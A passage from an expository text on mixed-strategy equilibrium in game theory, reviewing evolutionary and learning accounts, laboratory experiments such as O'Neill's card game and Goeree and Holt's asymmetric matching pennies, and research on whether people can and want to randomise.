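The population account has difficulty with games in which players know their roles, as people such as tax inspectors and taxpayers usually do. In both the 9-to-1 game and matching pennies, Row and Column are different roles, so the mixed equilibrium cannot be evolutionarily stable. Neither game has a strict equilibrium, so neither has a stable outcome by Maynard Smith's standard. That standard is demanding because it requires selection to eliminate every mutant strategy. A mixture that fails it may still persist for a long time if the populations drift around it.

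Roles also connect the population account to Aumann's, because ownership assigns an action to each party, as the mediator does at the junction. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* proves that when roles do not affect payoffs, the evolutionarily stable outcomes of conflicts with roles are exactly the strict, symmetric correlated equilibria of the underlying game.

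### Does learning reach a mixed equilibrium?

Suppose two people play matching pennies repeatedly, and each chooses the best reply to the other's last choice. If both start with heads, player 2 switches to tails, then player 1 does, then player 2 returns to heads, and player 1 follows. The cycle repeats every four rounds. Each player shows heads half the time, as in the equilibrium, but anyone who noticed the pattern could win every round.

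People with longer memories may reply to the other player's whole record, which is fictitious play again, now with real choices. The frequencies then approach the equilibrium in any two-by-two game, but the choices themselves may not look like equilibrium play. Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth discuss an objection by Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps, in which two people keep meeting in a corridor and want to pass on different sides. If both start out slightly expecting the other to keep left, both go right and collide. They keep colliding there until both records favour right, and then both go left and collide again. Each uses each side about half the time, as the mixed equilibrium requires, but they collide every time instead of about half the time.

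Ellison and Fudenberg (1998), in *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria*, combine learning with Harsanyi's private payoff differences. They examine whether a large population, whose members differ slightly in their payoffs and learn by a smoothed form of fictitious play, returns to a mixed equilibrium after a small disturbance. In games where two players have three actions each, it sometimes does. An equilibrium that uses every action is almost always stable if the game is zero-sum. In symmetric games it is almost always unstable, given a further condition on the payoff differences. For many equilibria, stability depends on how the payoff differences are distributed. The distribution hardly matters in Harsanyi's theorem, which is only about whether a nearby equilibrium exists, but it matters a good deal when people have to find that equilibrium by trial and error.

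### Rock-paper-scissors with eight players

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, tested these ideas in the laboratory. They ran eleven sessions of eight people each, in three-minute periods. Each person played against the average choice of the group. A coloured triangle on the screen showed what every possible mixture was earning at that moment, and players clicked on it to choose one. In the slow treatment, moving from one pure strategy to another took ten seconds.

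The two main games had the same equilibrium, with rock and paper at 25 per cent each and scissors at 50 per cent, and the same equilibrium payoff of 48 points. In the stable game, a win paid 60 or 30 points more than a tie and a loss paid 12 or 6 points less. In the unstable game, a win paid 12 or 6 points more and a loss 60 or 30 points less. If people keep moving towards the current best reply, the group should spiral in to the equilibrium in the stable game but settle into a permanent cycle in the unstable game, whose average differs slightly from the equilibrium.

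| Slow treatment | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium in both games | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 48 |
| Stable game, observed | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.500 | 48.03 |
| Unstable game, observed | 0.228 | 0.281 | 0.491 | 49.08 |
| Unstable game, average over the predicted cycle | 0.242 | 0.31 | 0.449 | 51.1 |

The averages are close to equilibrium, although the differences are statistically significant. But in one typical three-minute period of each game, the group's mixture circled the equilibrium ten or more times. The circles were larger in the unstable game, as predicted, and when the experimenters reversed the order in which the actions beat one another, the group circled the other way. The circles also persisted in the stable game. Even in later periods, the group was typically about 0.1 away from the equilibrium, measured as a distance between the two sets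 of frequencies.

The cycles were harder to see when everyone chose at the same time, every nine seconds. In the stable game, Cason and his colleagues then found no consistent direction of rotation, though a later reanalysis of the data did find cycles. *Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2009), an earlier experiment with random pairs and a fourth action called Dumb that was never a best reply, also reported no cycles. The coloured triangle may partly explain the cycles, because it shows everyone the same best reply at the same moment. People outside the laboratory seldom get such good information, so they may switch to the best reply less readily.

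The experiment supports mass action as a description of averages over time. It gives much less support to the idea of a steady state, because at most moments some action had a higher payoff than the others and people were moving towards it, which the totals alone would not show.

### Telling the accounts apart

We cannot tell from the proportion of Rows who play Up whether individual Rows randomise. Fixed habits and coin tosses can produce the same frequencies, as in Osborne's populations for matching pennies.

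Repeated choices by the same person are better than single choices for distinguishing individuals who randomise from a population of fixed types. Suppose that each Row plays the 9-to-1 game ten times, with a new and anonymous Column each time. If Rows toss fair coins, most will play Up between three and seven times, and only about one in 500 will play the same action all ten times. If Rows are fixed types, each will repeat one action all ten times. The Columns must be new because a Column who kept meeting the same Row would soon learn that Row's type.

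If play cycles, the overall frequency of Up rises and falls over time, and a person's choice depends on which action has recently earned a high payoff. Independent coin tosses would show no such dependence. To test the belief account, researchers also have to ask people what they expect, because the account allows a Row player to choose Up ten times in a row, provided that the player puts the chance of Left at one in ten.

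Harsanyi's Row is the hardest to classify. If Row's private bonus stays the same from day to day, Row looks like a fixed type. If the bonus changes independently each time, Row's choices alone cannot be distinguished from coin tosses.

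## Do people in laboratory games mix as the theory predicts?

Experimenters usually test mixed equilibrium by having the same people play one game many times. If Row follows the equilibrium strategy in a hundred rounds of the 9-to-1 game, Row should play Up about fifty times. Row's choices should also be serially independent, so someone who has seen the first 99 can do no better than guess the last. If Column follows the equilibrium strategy, Up and Down should earn Row about the same on average. This last prediction tests Column more than Row, because Column's mixture determines whether Row's two actions are equally good.

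Experimenters can test each prediction on the whole group or on each person, and the results may differ. If each player always makes the same choice, the group can still match the predicted frequency even though no individual does. The view that mixed strategies describe populations requires only the group to match, while the claim that individuals randomise requires each person to match, allowing for chance.

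### O'Neill's card game

Walker and Wooders, who reanalysed the data from Barry O'Neill's 1987 experiment, report in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* that it came closer to the predicted play than other laboratory tests of its kind. In O'Neill's game, two players each choose an Ace, a Two, a Three or a Joker without seeing the other's choice. Player 1 wins if both choose Jokers, or if they choose different cards and neither is a Joker. Player 2 wins otherwise.

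| Player 1's card | Player 2: Ace | Player 2: Two | Player 2: Three | Player 2: Joker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace | 2 wins | 1 wins | 1 wins | 2 wins |
| Two | 1 wins | 2 wins | 1 wins | 2 wins |
| Three | 1 wins | 1 wins | 2 wins | 2 wins |
| Joker | 2 wins | 2 wins | 2 wins | 1 wins |

Suppose player 2 plays the Joker with probability j and divides the rest evenly among the number cards. Player 1's Joker then wins with probability j. Player 1's Ace wins if player 2 shows a Two or a Three, so it wins with probability 2(1 − j)/3. These probabilities are equal when j = 0.4. The same calculation for player 2 also gives 0.4, so in equilibrium both players show the Joker 40 per cent of the time and each number card 20 per cent of the time. Player 1 wins 40 per cent of the rounds.

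O'Neill paid the winner of each round a nickel and the loser nothing. Because each round had only two possible results, players' attitudes to risk do not affect the equilibrium, which removes one common doubt about subjects' preferences. The players' interests are also directly opposed, so the equilibrium of the repeated game is to use the same mixture independently in every round. Twenty-five fixed pairs played 105 rounds each, for a total of 5,250 decisions.

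The averages were close to the prediction. In Walker and Wooders's subject-by-subject figures, those playing as player 1 chose the Joker 36 per cent of the time, and those playing as player 2 chose it 43 per cent of the time. Player 1 won 41 per cent of the rounds.

### The same data, player by player

The individual records look much less like the equilibrium. One subject in the role of player 1 chose the Joker in 16 per cent of the rounds and another in 54 per cent. Among those playing as player 2, the rate ranged from 23 to 72 per cent. Fourteen of the 50 subjects chose the Joker less than 30 per cent or more than 50 per cent of the time. If everyone had drawn cards with the equilibrium probabilities, only about two would have done so.

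Some of these departures cost the subjects money. In the fourth pair, player 2 chose the Joker in 76 of the 105 rounds. Player 1 could have won all 76 by always choosing the Joker, provided player 2 didn't notice and adjust, but chose it only 35 times and won 44 rounds in total. Player 1 won 83 per cent of the time with the Joker and 21 per cent with the number cards.

Walker and Wooders tested whether each subject's Joker and number cards won equally often. Their test wrongly rejects a true prediction about 5 per cent of the time, so luck alone should produce two or three rejections among 50 people, but they found ten. If every subject's win rates were really equal, the combined records would have a probability of about one in a hundred trillion. In *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) applied a newer test to the same decisions and also firmly rejected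 equal win rates.

To test serial independence, Walker and Wooders counted runs, unbroken stretches of the same choice. If we treat the number cards as one action, the sequence Joker, Joker, Ace, Two, Joker has three runs. Random play usually produces a number of runs within a certain range, and 15 of the 50 subjects fell outside it. Thirteen of those had too many runs, so they switched between the Joker and the number cards too often, as people generally do when they try to make up a random sequence.

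Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalysed O'Neill's data and concluded that they supported the theory less than O'Neill had indicated. They found strong serial correlation in players' choices, and several players' choices also depended on what their opponent had done earlier. They took this dependence as evidence that the players did not believe their opponents were following the equilibrium, since there is no point in studying the past moves of an opponent who draws each card independently.

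That inference is reasonable but not certain, because an indifferent player can choose on any basis, including the opponent's last card. Either way, the choices were not independent draws, so an alert opponent could have profited from the pattern. Brown and Rosenthal also found no sign that play moved towards the equilibrium as the subjects gained experience.

### Later versions of the experiment

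In 1992 Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel tested a zero-sum game with five actions per player. *Minimax Play by Teams* (Okano, 2008) lists their experiment among several in which choice frequencies varied much more across subjects than the theory allows. Shachat returned to O'Neill's game in *Mixed strategy play and the minimax hypothesis* (2002) to find out why the prediction fails. He elicited subjects' mixed strategies with a new method, and their choices still did not match the equilibrium.

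Okano repeated O'Neill's game at the University of Tokyo, using colours instead of cards because O'Neill's subjects had favoured the Ace. Subjects played at computers against the same anonymous opponent throughout, and each win paid 50 yen (about 43 US cents). Eighteen pairs of individuals played in one treatment and eighteen pairs of two-person teams in another. Okano analysed the first 132 rounds.

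The group averages were again close to the prediction, with every combination of actions occurring within one or two percentage points of its predicted frequency, for both individuals and teams. When each individual and team was tested separately, 8 of the 36 individuals and 3 of the 36 teams had choice frequencies that departed significantly from the equilibrium. The table below compares the other tests with those on O'Neill's data.

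| | Number tested | Unequal win rates | Serial dependence | Rejections expected by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill's subjects | 50 | 10 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Okano's individuals | 36 | 8 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Okano's teams | 36 | 3 | 5 | 1.8 |

The individual players in Okano's Tokyo experiment departed from the predicted frequencies and win rates much as O'Neill's had, but the evidence of serial dependence was weaker. Most of those whose choices were dependent repeated themselves too often, whereas O'Neill's subjects had switched too often. Okano mentions a suggestion by Slonim, Erev and Roth that people alternate more when they flip cards face to face than when they click on a screen. If so, the pattern depends on the setting, and experimenters should not expect to find one fixed habit.

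The teams' results are the most encouraging for the theory. Each team was two students who could talk to each other, with no more training than the individuals and the same money at stake per person. The teams came close to the equilibrium frequencies, and their opponents' actions were about equally good against them. However, the teams' choices were still not serially independent. Okano suggests that people working alone find it hard to recognise an unprofitable habit, and that a partner helps them notice it.

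### Why the averages often look right

The averages in these games may be close to the theory's predictions partly because of which games were chosen. In ordinary matching pennies, people who choose arbitrarily will show heads about half the time, and so will people who follow the theory. Telling them apart requires a game whose equilibrium is far from an even split.

Erev, Roth and Slonim (2016), in *Minimax across a population of games*, generated two-by-two games at random. For each game they drew four probabilities and used them as Row's chances of winning a fixed prize in the four cells. Column had the remaining chance in each cell. They kept the first ten games whose only equilibrium was in mixed strategies. Nine pairs of students in the United States and Israel played each game 500 times, knowing all the probabilities and earning about three or four cents a win. Because each round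 paid a fixed prize or nothing, attitudes to risk did not affect the predictions.

Erev and colleagues tested how often each combination of actions occurred, and the equilibrium prediction failed for all 90 pairs. The size of the error varied widely between games. Subjects were further from equilibrium in games whose equilibrium was further from an even split between the actions. The rankings of the ten games by these two distances had a correlation of 0.98.

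In the most lopsided game, the theory predicts that Row will choose the first of Row's two actions 98.5 per cent of the time and Column will choose the first of Column's 20.6 per cent of the time. In the first hundred rounds, Row chose the first action 80 per cent of the time and Column 63 per cent. Row's departure from the prediction lowered Row's chance of winning, because against Columns who played this way the second action had about a 45 per cent chance of winning and the first had 74. Column's departure was a good response to Row's error, because Column's first action wins four times in five when Row chooses the second. With Row choosing the second action a fifth of the time, Column could expect to win about 37 per cent of rounds with the first action and 24 per cent with the other.

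Another 90 pairs played the same games without knowing the payoff probabilities or seeing their opponents' choices, so they could learn only from their own wins and losses. The equilibrium prediction failed for 84 of these pairs, and their play moved further from it as the games became more lopsided, at about the same rate as for the pairs who knew the payoffs. Since knowing the payoffs made so little difference, the subjects who knew them were probably not working out the equilibrium. An average close to the prediction in a nearly even game is therefore weak evidence that people play equilibrium strategies.

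### The own-payoff effect

In the 9-to-1 game, a bigger prize for Row when the players choose Up and Left should change how often Column plays Left but not how often Row plays Up, because Row's equilibrium probabilities depend only on Column's payoffs. In most experiments, however, people choose an action more often when their own payoff from it rises, which is called the own-payoff effect.

Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested this with students at the University of Virginia. In their basic game, Row received 80 cents if the players chose Top and Left or Bottom and Right, and 40 cents otherwise. Column received whichever of the two amounts Row did not. They then changed only Row's payoff at Top and Left, first to $3.20 and then to 44 cents.

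These games are similar to the running example. If we subtract 40 from every payoff and divide by 40, no comparison between expected payoffs changes. The $3.20 game becomes the 9-to-1 game with 7 in place of the 9, and the 44-cent game becomes the same game with 0.1 in place of the 9. In every version, Row should choose Top half the time. The results come from Goeree and Holt's *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*.

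| Row's payoff at Top and Left | Top, equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, equilibrium | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| $3.20 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Of 25 row players in each game, 24 chose Top when it could pay $3.20, but only two did when it could pay 44 cents. Goeree and Holt conclude that the theory's prediction works in the basic game "only by coincidence", because that game's payoffs are symmetrical.

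The Columns were much closer to their predicted frequencies, but probably not for the reason the theory gives. In the $3.20 game's equilibrium, Column chooses Right seven times in eight because this makes Row indifferent between Top and Bottom. But against Rows who nearly always chose Top, Right paid an average of 78 cents and Left paid 42. The 21 Columns who chose Right seem to have correctly expected Row to try for the large prize.

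The Row players also chose sensibly. Four of the 25 Column players chose Left, which made Top worth an average of 85 cents to a Row player and Bottom 74 cents. If one of those four had chosen Right instead, Bottom would have been worth slightly more than Top. A small forecasting error could therefore lead a Row player to the wrong choice, but it does not account for the failure of the theory's prediction that half the Row players would choose Bottom.

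Goeree and Holt had each pair play the game once, after practice with other games. This avoids an objection Nash made to an early RAND Corporation experiment with repeated play, that many rounds with the same opponent amount to a single large game unless the players' interests are opposed. But a single round gives people no chance to learn, so it leaves open whether the effect survives repetition.

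The tendency to favour the action with the large prize also appeared in experiments that Jack Ochs published in 1995. Goeree and Holt describe the asymmetry in one of his games as similar to that in their $3.20 game, which makes it close to the running example too. His Row players chose the action with the large prize about 63 per cent of the time, according to *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (2023), and the tendency persisted after as many as 50 rounds. Ochs asked his subjects to state how many times they would take each action in the next ten rounds. They did not have to produce a random sequence themselves, so a lack of skill at randomising cannot explain why they chose the wrong proportions.

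In 2000 Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and a colleague reported a similar experiment in which Rows chose the large-prize action between 59 and 64 per cent of the time. Repetition therefore makes the effect much smaller than the 46 points that Goeree and Holt found, but a gap of ten to fifteen points remains.

*Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* reports almost no own-payoff effect among students at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who played Goeree and Holt's two asymmetric games for 50 rounds each. In the $3.20 version, Rows were on average within three points of an even split, a statistically insignificant difference. In the 44-cent version, they leaned slightly towards the action with their larger payoff. The paper suggests that people from collectivist cultures may be better at taking another person's perspective, which players need to do to find a mixed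 equilibrium. Results from one laboratory cannot establish this, and these sessions, unlike Goeree and Holt's, allowed repetition.

The Chinese result supports the theory less than it first appears to, because the Columns were far from equilibrium. In one session of the $3.20 game they chose Right 71 per cent of the time instead of the predicted 87.5. At that rate, Top was worth 121 to Row and Bottom only 68. Rows who divided their choices evenly matched the predicted frequencies but gave up a good deal of money. Individual Rows also differed, and much of the agreement with the theory came from averaging across them.

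### Small stakes, short practice and flat payoffs

Defenders of mixed equilibrium can reply that students playing for nickels have little reason to think hard. Gauriot and colleagues add that students know the rules of an experimental game but have "neither the experience, the time, nor the incentive to learn to play well".

Higher stakes have not clearly brought play closer to the equilibrium. Okano paid more than eight times as much per win as O'Neill had, before allowing for inflation, and individual players still departed from the equilibrium in a similar way. In Goeree and Holt's games, quadrupling the largest prize moved row players from almost exactly the predicted frequency to nearly as far from it as possible. Neither comparison isolates the effect of stakes, since Okano also changed the subjects and the equipment, and Goeree and Holt changed only one of the row player's payoffs.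 Nobody's livelihood depended on any of these games, which is one reason researchers turned to professional sport.

Further evidence on whether practice brings players closer to equilibrium is inconsistent. Erev and colleagues analysed the first and last hundred of their 500 rounds separately. In the last hundred, the equilibrium prediction still failed for every fully informed pair and was still least accurate in the lopsided games. The column players at Tsinghua did move closer to equilibrium in three of the four treatments. In one session of the $3.20 game, their use of Right began near 66 per cent and rose by about a quarter of a point per round. At that rate it would have reached about 78 per cent by the fiftieth round, still short of the equilibrium 87.5 per cent.

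Erev and colleagues offer a reason why practice can move people away from the equilibrium. Suppose that both players in the 9-to-1 game begin near an even split. Up is then worth about 4.5 to Row and Down about 0.5, so a Row who learns from experience will play Up more often, although the equilibrium frequency is one half. Column meanwhile learns to play Right. Down becomes the better choice for Row only once Column plays Left less than one time in ten, and if Column learns slowly, reaching that point may take longer than the experiment lasts.

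Flat payoffs are a more serious difficulty for testing the theory. A player loses nothing by choosing any action in the mix when the opponent is at the equilibrium, and loses little by choosing carelessly when the opponent is near it. In O'Neill's experiment, the second players chose the Joker just under 43 per cent of the time on average. A first player who always chose the Joker against such an opponent would win fewer than three more rounds out of 105 than one who used the equilibrium mixture, a gain of about 14 cents.

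In several experiments of the 1960s and early 1970s, Bernhardt Lieberman, David Messick and others had people play zero-sum games against a computer that followed its equilibrium strategy. The players did not settle on their own equilibrium strategies. This result illustrates the indifference objection, and defenders of the theory cannot dismiss it as a failure of intelligence.

Flat payoffs do not explain all the departures, though. The player in O'Neill's fourth pair who neglected the Joker missed 32 wins, or $1.60, when the pair earned $5.25 in total. The four Columns who chose Left in the $3.20 game each gave up about 37 cents, on average, in a single decision. Playing badly also loses little only if the opponent plays close to the equilibrium, and many opponents did not.

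### Subjects who care about more than their own money

As Nachbar pointed out, experimenters control only the prizes, so subjects who dislike risk or care about the other player may be playing a different game from the one the experimenter designed. This reply is weak against O'Neill's experiment because exactly one player wins each nickel. Even a subject who takes some pleasure in the other's success will want to win, as long as their own win matters more to them, so the equilibrium does not change.

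Risk aversion cannot explain the choices of Goeree and Holt's Row players either. The prediction that Row chooses Top half the time comes from Column's payoffs, which are always either 40 or 80 cents. If Row does choose Top half the time, Left and Right both give Column an even chance of each amount, so they are equally good however much Column dislikes risk. Risk aversion in Row would change only the prediction for Column.

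Caring about the other player does change the prediction for Row. Suppose that Column, in the 9-to-1 game, values each unit of Row's payoff at one-twentieth of a unit of Column's own. If Row plays Up with probability p, Left is worth 1 − p + 0.45p to Column, because Up and Left gives Row 9, and Right is worth p + 0.05(1 − p). These are equal when p is about 0.63, which is how often Row plays Up in equilibrium. Slight generosity on Column's part would be enough to produce an effect as large as the one Ochs found.

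But the same generosity cannot account for Goeree and Holt's other games. For Row to choose Top 96 per cent of the time in the $3.20 game, Column would have to value Row's money at nearly 14 per cent of their own. With that weight, Row would choose Top about 47 per cent of the time in equilibrium in the 44-cent game, but only 8 per cent of Rows did. Matching the 8 per cent would require Column to value Row's money at about 92 per cent of their own. Spite makes the fit to the $3.20 game worse, since it pushes Row's equilibrium frequency of Top below one half.

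## Can people act randomly, and do they ever want to?

O'Neill's subjects switched between the Joker and the number cards more often than they would have if they were choosing at random. They may have tried to be unpredictable and failed, or they may not have tried at all. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied the first possibility by asking people to make up random sequences outside of any game.

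### Making up a random sequence

Wagenaar (1972), in *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects*, reviewed 15 experiments in which adults had to imitate a random process such as coin tossing. Almost all the experimenters found systematic departures from randomness, and most found that people alternated too much. The exception was an experiment by Ross, whose subjects stamped an X or an O on cards. Wagenaar suspected that bored subjects had kept using the same stamp, which would have hidden the usual tendency to switch. He could not determine the cause of that tendency because the experiments differed in too many ways. Some offered two options and others 26, and the sequences ran from 20 items to 2,520.

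A sequence can have the right proportions and still be predictable. Wagenaar's example is the alphabet repeated endlessly, which uses every letter equally often.

People may struggle to act randomly partly because they have a mistaken idea of what chance looks like. Bar-Hillel and Wagenaar (1991), in *The perception of randomness*, found that people expect a short series of coin tosses to contain about as many heads as tails and no long runs, but 46 per cent of all ten-toss series contain a run of at least four heads or four tails. *The role of the working memory storage component in a random-like series generation* (2024) cites experiments in which people judged sequences that alternate 60 to 70 per cent of the time to be more random than sequences that alternate half the time, as a fair coin does on average.

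People may also understand randomness but fail to produce it. Falk and Konold compare them to people who can recognise a scene but cannot draw it. Wagenaar found two studies in which subjects could pick out the truly random sequences and three, including one of his own, in which they could not.

According to older accounts, people asked for random numbers fall back on habits such as counting upwards, and have to keep suppressing them. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, propose instead that people find each new item by moving a short way from the last one, and tend to keep moving in the same direction. The researchers asked people to call out random heights of British men or women, first as if all heights were equally likely and then in proportion to how common each height is. Most people's answers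 followed a bell curve more closely the second time. But people repeated a height 1.5 per cent of the time and changed direction 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 and 65 per cent when the researchers shuffled the same answers.

A second experiment used syllables that people had only just learned, so old habits are unlikely to explain the results. People still repeated a syllable only 4 per cent of the time, compared with the 15 per cent expected by chance. The account fits ordered items such as heights better than it fits Up and Down, which have no options between them. But the heights experiment suggests that people can produce uneven proportions when asked, and that their main difficulty is making each choice independent of earlier ones.

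### Playing against an opponent

In 1992 Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu criticised tests that instruct people to be random. According to *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, they thought the instructions themselves could push people towards non-random behaviour. They considered a two-person zero-sum game a better test, because random play is the best policy there even though nobody asks for it.

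*Characterizing human random-sequence generation* (Wong, Merholz and Maoz, 2021) compared the two kinds of task in the same people. Students first made up a random sequence of 200 choices among rock, paper and scissors, then played 200 rounds against a computer, then made up another sequence. The computer predicted each student's next move from patterns in their past moves and results. Wong and colleagues measured randomness by how little a program could compress each sequence, since any repeated pattern allows a shorter description.

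During the game, the students' sequences were statistically indistinguishable from a computer's pseudo-random ones. Telling students that they had to be random to win did not make their sequences more random, and the improvement seen during the game disappeared when it ended. A shortage of long repetitions explained up to 29 per cent of the differences in randomness.

These results need some caution, because Wong and colleagues removed 12 of the 111 students before the analysis for having sequences with outlying scores. Compression is also only one test, and Wagenaar had pointed out that proving a sequence random means ruling out every regularity. But the direction of the effect agrees with earlier matching-pennies experiments, in which players' choices were more independent than the sequences people make up on request. Random-looking play may not require an opponent who is trying to exploit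 the player. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, players' choices looked random at the group level against opponents who made no such attempt.

How much a remaining habit hurts a player depends on the game. In matching pennies, a player who switches sides 60 per cent of the time loses an average of 20 cents a round to an opponent who always expects a switch. In the 9-to-1 game, the same habit can help Row, even if it comes from a lack of skill. Suppose Row plays Up half the time overall but switches after 60 per cent of rounds, and an alert Column plays Left after Up and Right after Down. Row then averages 3.6 after Up and 0.4 after Down, or 2 overall, more than twice the equilibrium payoff. Column also gains, winning 60 per cent of rounds instead of half. This is not an equilibrium, since Row would do better still by repeating Up after Up.

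### Choosing the odds and carrying them out

A die or a computer can randomise for a player, who then only has to choose the odds. This should bring people to equilibrium if they use the wrong proportions only because they are bad at randomising. But in the experiments of Ochs and Shachat, subjects who chose proportions instead of single actions still missed the equilibrium. Poor randomising may therefore explain why people switch actions too often, but not why they use the wrong proportions.

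A randomising device also helps experimenters interpret what players do. A player who plays Up in six rounds out of ten may be randomising, learning or changing their mind, but one who asks a computer to play Up with probability 0.6 has chosen to randomise. That choice may still not show a preference for randomising if the player thinks both actions are equally good, so researchers have also looked for people who prefer to randomise even when they have to give something up to do it.

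### Different answers to the same question

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) gave 80 students in Los Angeles choices between pairs of lotteries, with prizes that depended on the roll of a four-sided die. In one pair, the first lottery paid 10 tokens on two faces and 90 on the other two, and the second paid 32, 45, 45 and 56. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar. Each student received the prize from only one of these choices, picked at random at the end, so nobody could gain by collecting a variety of lotteries.

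In the first part of the experiment, each question came up several times, scattered among the others, and 90 per cent of students gave different answers to the same question at least once. They could have forgotten their earlier answers or changed mood. In a later part, students knew they would see each question three times in a row, yet 71 per cent still changed their answer to at least one. Almost all of these changes came on questions where neither lottery was clearly better.

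Since only one round counted, a student who chose the first lottery twice and the second once had in effect chosen to receive the first with probability 2/3. On one appearance of each question in the first part, students could also pay a token (5 cents) to have the computer toss a coin between the two lotteries, and 29 per cent did so at least once. Someone who maximises expected payoff would never pay, because a coin toss between two lotteries is never worth more than the better one.

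The students seem to have changed their answers deliberately. When a difficult question appeared three times in a row, they typically took seven seconds over the first answer and two over each of the others, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. In a questionnaire, 79 per cent of those who had varied their answers said they had done so on purpose, mostly to hedge or diversify, and only one said the options had seemed equally good. People do not always report their own motives accurately, and Agranov and Ortoleva accept that they cannot rule out preferences that fluctuate from one moment to the next.

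People do not seem to randomise only because the stakes are small. When 26 students at the California Institute of Technology faced the question with the 10 and 90 tokens for ten times as much money, 13 changed their answers. In other groups, 34 per cent changed their answers when choosing between earlier and later payments, and 42 per cent when choosing how to divide money among three people. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) replicated the main result in *Beyond Noise* and found that neither the difficulty of a question nor mental load explained it. People randomised more when prominent features of the lotteries, such as the chances of the best and worst prizes, favoured different options.

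### Vouchers and university places

In *Flipping a Coin*, Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2014) had students in Berlin choose twice between a package of shopping vouchers worth €24 in two shops and a single €19 voucher. The first choice counted with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. Students could receive only one prize, so choosing differently the second time amounted to choosing a lottery between the two, and 28 per cent did so.

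Random wavering does not explain this well. In a control group that made only one choice, 81 per cent took the package. If people simply wavered, the same share of the others' second choices should have been for the package, but only 64 per cent were. People also tended to put their favourite first, where it had the better chance.

In another experiment, Dwenger and colleagues offered students two vouchers of equal value. When students chose twice, 28 per cent picked each voucher once. When other students could pick the same odds directly from a list, 53 per cent picked a lottery. The wish to randomise therefore depends heavily on how the experimenter presents the choice, which makes it hard to treat as a taste of fixed strength.

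Dwenger and colleagues also looked for the same behaviour in applications to study medicine and related subjects at German universities. A central office fills the places in stages, and applicants submit a separate ranking of universities for each stage, all at the same time. An applicant whose rankings differ leaves the result partly to chance. Of 224,016 applicants, 64 per cent submitted different rankings. Most may have had good reasons, because the rules sometimes reward a tactical ranking. Among the 8,508 for whom the researchers could rule out such reasons, 14 per cent still submitted different rankings. At least a fifth of those ended up at a university they liked less than one they could have had.

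Some applicants may have misunderstood the complicated rules. But the published version of the study, Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018), adds a survey of applicants that suggests they randomised intentionally.

### When a mixture is better than either action

None of these people faced an opponent who could respond. Agranov and Ortoleva describe an experiment by Kircher and others in which about a third of people chose a lottery between keeping €7.50 for themselves and sharing €10 equally with a partner, but even there the partner had no move. A taste for randomising would support mixed equilibrium only if it led players to the right odds, and theories of that taste make different predictions for the 9-to-1 game.

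One theory concerns ambiguity, which is uncertainty that a person cannot express as a single probability. A person averse to ambiguity may consider a range of probabilities and choose the action with the highest worst-case expected payoff. Zollman shows that such a person can strictly prefer a mixture, because mixing improves the worst case but worsens the best one.

Suppose Row thinks that Column plays Left between 5 and 20 per cent of the time. Up is worth least, 0.45, if Column plays Left 5 per cent of the time, and Down is worth least, 0.8, if Column plays Left 20 per cent of the time. Playing Up with probability 1/10 is worth 0.9 whatever Column does, and no other mixture has as good a worst case. The same holds for any range that extends on both sides of 10 per cent. Row therefore has a strict reason to mix, but in the maximin proportions instead of the equilibrium ones. In matching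 pennies, where the two are the same, an ambiguity-averse player who is unsure whether the opponent favours heads or tails would show heads exactly half the time.

Expected payoff can be calculated by starting with the worst outcome and adding each improvement multiplied by the chance of getting it. In another theory, which Zollman discusses, the philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that a person may transform those chances first. Someone who replaces each chance with its square root, for instance, treats 1 per cent as 10 per cent and so overrates long shots. Zollman gives a gamble in which such a person does best by mixing two actions with probabilities of about 0.52 and 0.48.

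If Row weighs chances in this way in the 9-to-1 game and Column plays Left 10 per cent of the time, Row plays Up for certain, so Column prefers Right. Row plays Up exactly half the time only when Column plays Left about 1.5 per cent of the time, and Row then strictly prefers that mixture to any other.

| Row's strategy | Worst case if Left is between 5% and 20% | Value with square-root weighting if Left is 1.5% |
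|---|---|---|
| Always Up | 0.45 | 1.09 |
| Always Down | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Up with probability 1/10 | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| Up with probability 1/2 | 0.70 | 1.39 |

This gives Row the equilibrium proportions and a reason to use them, but it does not do the same for Column. Column can get only 1 or 0, so Column wants the best chance of getting 1, however Column weighs probabilities. When Row plays Up half the time, that chance is one half whatever Column does. Column therefore has no reason to play Left 1.5 per cent of the time, and the indifference objection still applies to Column.

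Agranov and Ortoleva explain their results with a theory of hedging. In this theory, a person is unsure how to value money at risk, considers several valuations, and judges each lottery by the least favourable one. Mixing helps when different options look bad under different valuations. In the equilibrium of the 9-to-1 game, Row's options differ in this way, since Up gives a 10 per cent chance of 9 and Down a 90 per cent chance of 1. In matching pennies, the simplest game that needs a mixed equilibrium, heads and tails give the same even chance of the same dollar, so a player has nothing to hedge.

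Dwenger and colleagues explain randomising by regret. Their "responsibility averse" person dislikes choosing an option that may turn out to be wrong, and feels less to blame if a coin made the choice. This could lead either player to randomise in any game where a definite choice may go wrong. But the theory implies only that a person who randomises will give their preferred option the higher probability. It doesn't determine the exact probability, and it doesn't predict which action will be more likely when both are equally good.

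### After the coin has landed

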